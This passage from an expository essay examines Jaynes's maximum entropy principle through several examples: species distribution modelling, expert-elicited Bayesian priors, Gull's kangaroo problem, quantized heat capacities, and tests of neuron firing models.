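The choice of comparison places mattered more than the choice of method. One neural network scored 0.801 when Arens and colleagues compared the sightings with points spread evenly over the land, and 0.855 when they used places where people had recorded other species. Sightings cluster near roads and towns, so a comparison with the whole map partly measures where people go. In MaxEnt the comparison places act as the base measure, because the method chooses the distribution closest to uniform over them. The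 principle also leaves the choice of base measure open for a coin's bias.

Good predictions of where species live are only weak evidence for Jaynes's philosophy. Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models*, note that MaxEnt is mathematically equivalent to Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts, so a statistician who has never heard of Jaynes could fit the same model. They also used a neural network to learn which functions of the environment to use, and this improved on MaxEnt in all six regions of the older test data.

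### Priors from what an expert says

An expert's statements can also serve as constraints. Suppose a doctor expects about 35 percent of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building priors, turns this into the Beta density with the same mean and spread, roughly Beta(7.6, 14.1). Maximising entropy with an even base measure instead gives a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The two densities differ in entropy by about 0.01 bits, so it hardly matters which one we use.

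The difference is larger if the expert states probabilities for ranges. In another of the package's examples, an expert gives a 25 percent chance that the response rate is below 0.20, 60 percent that it is below 0.35 and 80 percent that it is below 0.50. Maximising entropy spreads the probability evenly between each pair of stated points.

| Response rate | Probability | Maximum-entropy density |
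|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.33 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Under this prior, a rate just below 0.35 is 1.75 times as probable as one just above it, only because the expert was asked about 0.35. *bayprior* instead fits a smooth curve, which adds an assumption the expert did not state but almost certainly believes.

If someone says only that a coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum-entropy prior is uniform on that interval and zero outside it. But people who state a range seldom mean that everything outside it is impossible. Under this prior, even after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss would still be below 0.6.

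Applied Bayesians generally advise against stopping at the maximum-entropy prior. Timm (2025), in *Kangaroos, Foster's, and E.T. Jaynes*, recalls that his teachers valued the principle for building intuition but did not recommend it for choosing priors. The usual advice is to use a *weakly informative* prior, which rules out unreasonable values without excluding any that might make sense. Timm takes this advice from the guidance for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. He still finds it useful to work out the maximum-entropy prior first, as a baseline for adding knowledge. For an ordinary coin, we could start from the uniform prior on the bias and add what we know about mints, which might lead to something like Beta(50, 50).

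An expert's figures may also be too imprecise to serve as constraints. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) mentions evidence that the choice of graph can affect the prior that even experienced statisticians set. The package *elicito* (2025) guides users through elicitation but is not meant to automate it fully. An expert's figure of 0.35 is in effect an imprecise measurement, and it would make sense to allow a margin around it, as ecologists do with their averages.

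### The kangaroo problem

Timm's title refers to a problem Jaynes took from the physicist Steve Gull. In the version in *entropy of kangaroos* (2013), one third of kangaroos are left-handed and one third drink beer. The task is to find the probability that a kangaroo is a left-handed beer drinker.

Let x be the probability that a kangaroo is left-handed and drinks beer. Then 1/3 − x of kangaroos are left-handed and don't drink beer, 1/3 − x are right-handed and drink beer, and 1/3 + x are right-handed and don't drink beer. Any x from 0 to 1/3 fits the information. The entropy is 1.585 bits at x = 0 and 0.918 bits at x = 1/3, and it peaks at 1.837 bits when x = 1/9, which is 1/3 × 1/3. Maximising entropy therefore makes the two traits independent, as it did with two tosses.

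The most sensible guess for the probability that a single kangaroo has both traits seems to be 1/9, but the share of the population with both can easily be different. Suppose half of all kangaroos belong to a species in which each trait has probability 1/2, and half to one in which each has probability 1/6, with the traits unrelated within each species. One third of all kangaroos still have each trait, but the share with both is (1/4 + 1/36)/2 = 0.139, a quarter more than 1/9. Real species do differ in handedness. Using data from a 2015 study, Timm found that 80 percent of red kangaroos and 68 percent of eastern greys are left-handed.

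The species here play the same role as a coin's unknown bias. Timm describes how Jaynes extended the problem to a large population, where the simplest maximum-entropy prior gives a very narrow range for the proportions. For 10,000 independent kangaroos, it puts the share with both traits at 0.111, give or take 0.003. A range this narrow should make us ask whether we have left something out, such as the ancestors and environment that kangaroos share. Treating unknown correlations as absent may cause only a small error for a pair of traits, but it caused an enormous one for the 40 cells in the salamander's retina.

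### Failed predictions and missing constraints

Jaynes's example of a failure that revealed a missing constraint was that Gibbs's method predicted the wrong heat capacities. The calculation for a single vibrating atom in a solid shows where the error came from. If the atom's energy can be any positive number and we know the average, maximising entropy gives an exponential density. The average energy is kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so warming the atom by one degree takes the energy k at any temperature. But measured heat capacities fall when a solid gets cold.

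Now suppose the energy comes only in steps of size ε. The same principle with the same kind of constraint gives an average energy of

ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1).

At high temperatures, the energy steps make little difference. When kT equals the step size ε, the heat capacity is 0.92k, but when kT is ε/5 it is only 0.17k. As Jaynes recounts, Planck found the steps for radiation, Einstein and Debye for solids, and Bohr for single atoms, and by 1927 the theory was nearly in its present form. Physicists took more than two decades to get from the failure to that theory. Once again, the list of possibilities was wrong, and the missing information was about which energies are possible rather than another average.

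The earlier objection, that one can blame any failure on an unknown constraint, is literally true. Any distribution p that gives every case a positive probability is the maximum-entropy distribution for some constraint. If we fix the average of ln p at its value under p, the general solution with λ = 1 is p itself. Someone who already knows the right answer can therefore always find a constraint that leads to it.

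Jaynes accepted that the mathematics cannot determine whether a user has included all the relevant information, and that only comparing the results with experiment can. On this view, the principle is a procedure for building models, which experiments then test. The claim that firing rates and pairwise correlations suffice to model a group of neurons can be tested this way. Recordings support it for the packed groups that Meshulam and colleagues studied, but contradict it for the scattered ones.

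The procedure can also be tested against alternatives. When the Ising model overestimates how often three cells fire together, a follower of Jaynes will look for another constraint, while Morales and colleagues change the entropy function. Both changes can fit the recordings that exposed the problem. A fairer test would fit each model to half of a recording, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and compare how well they predict the patterns in the other half.
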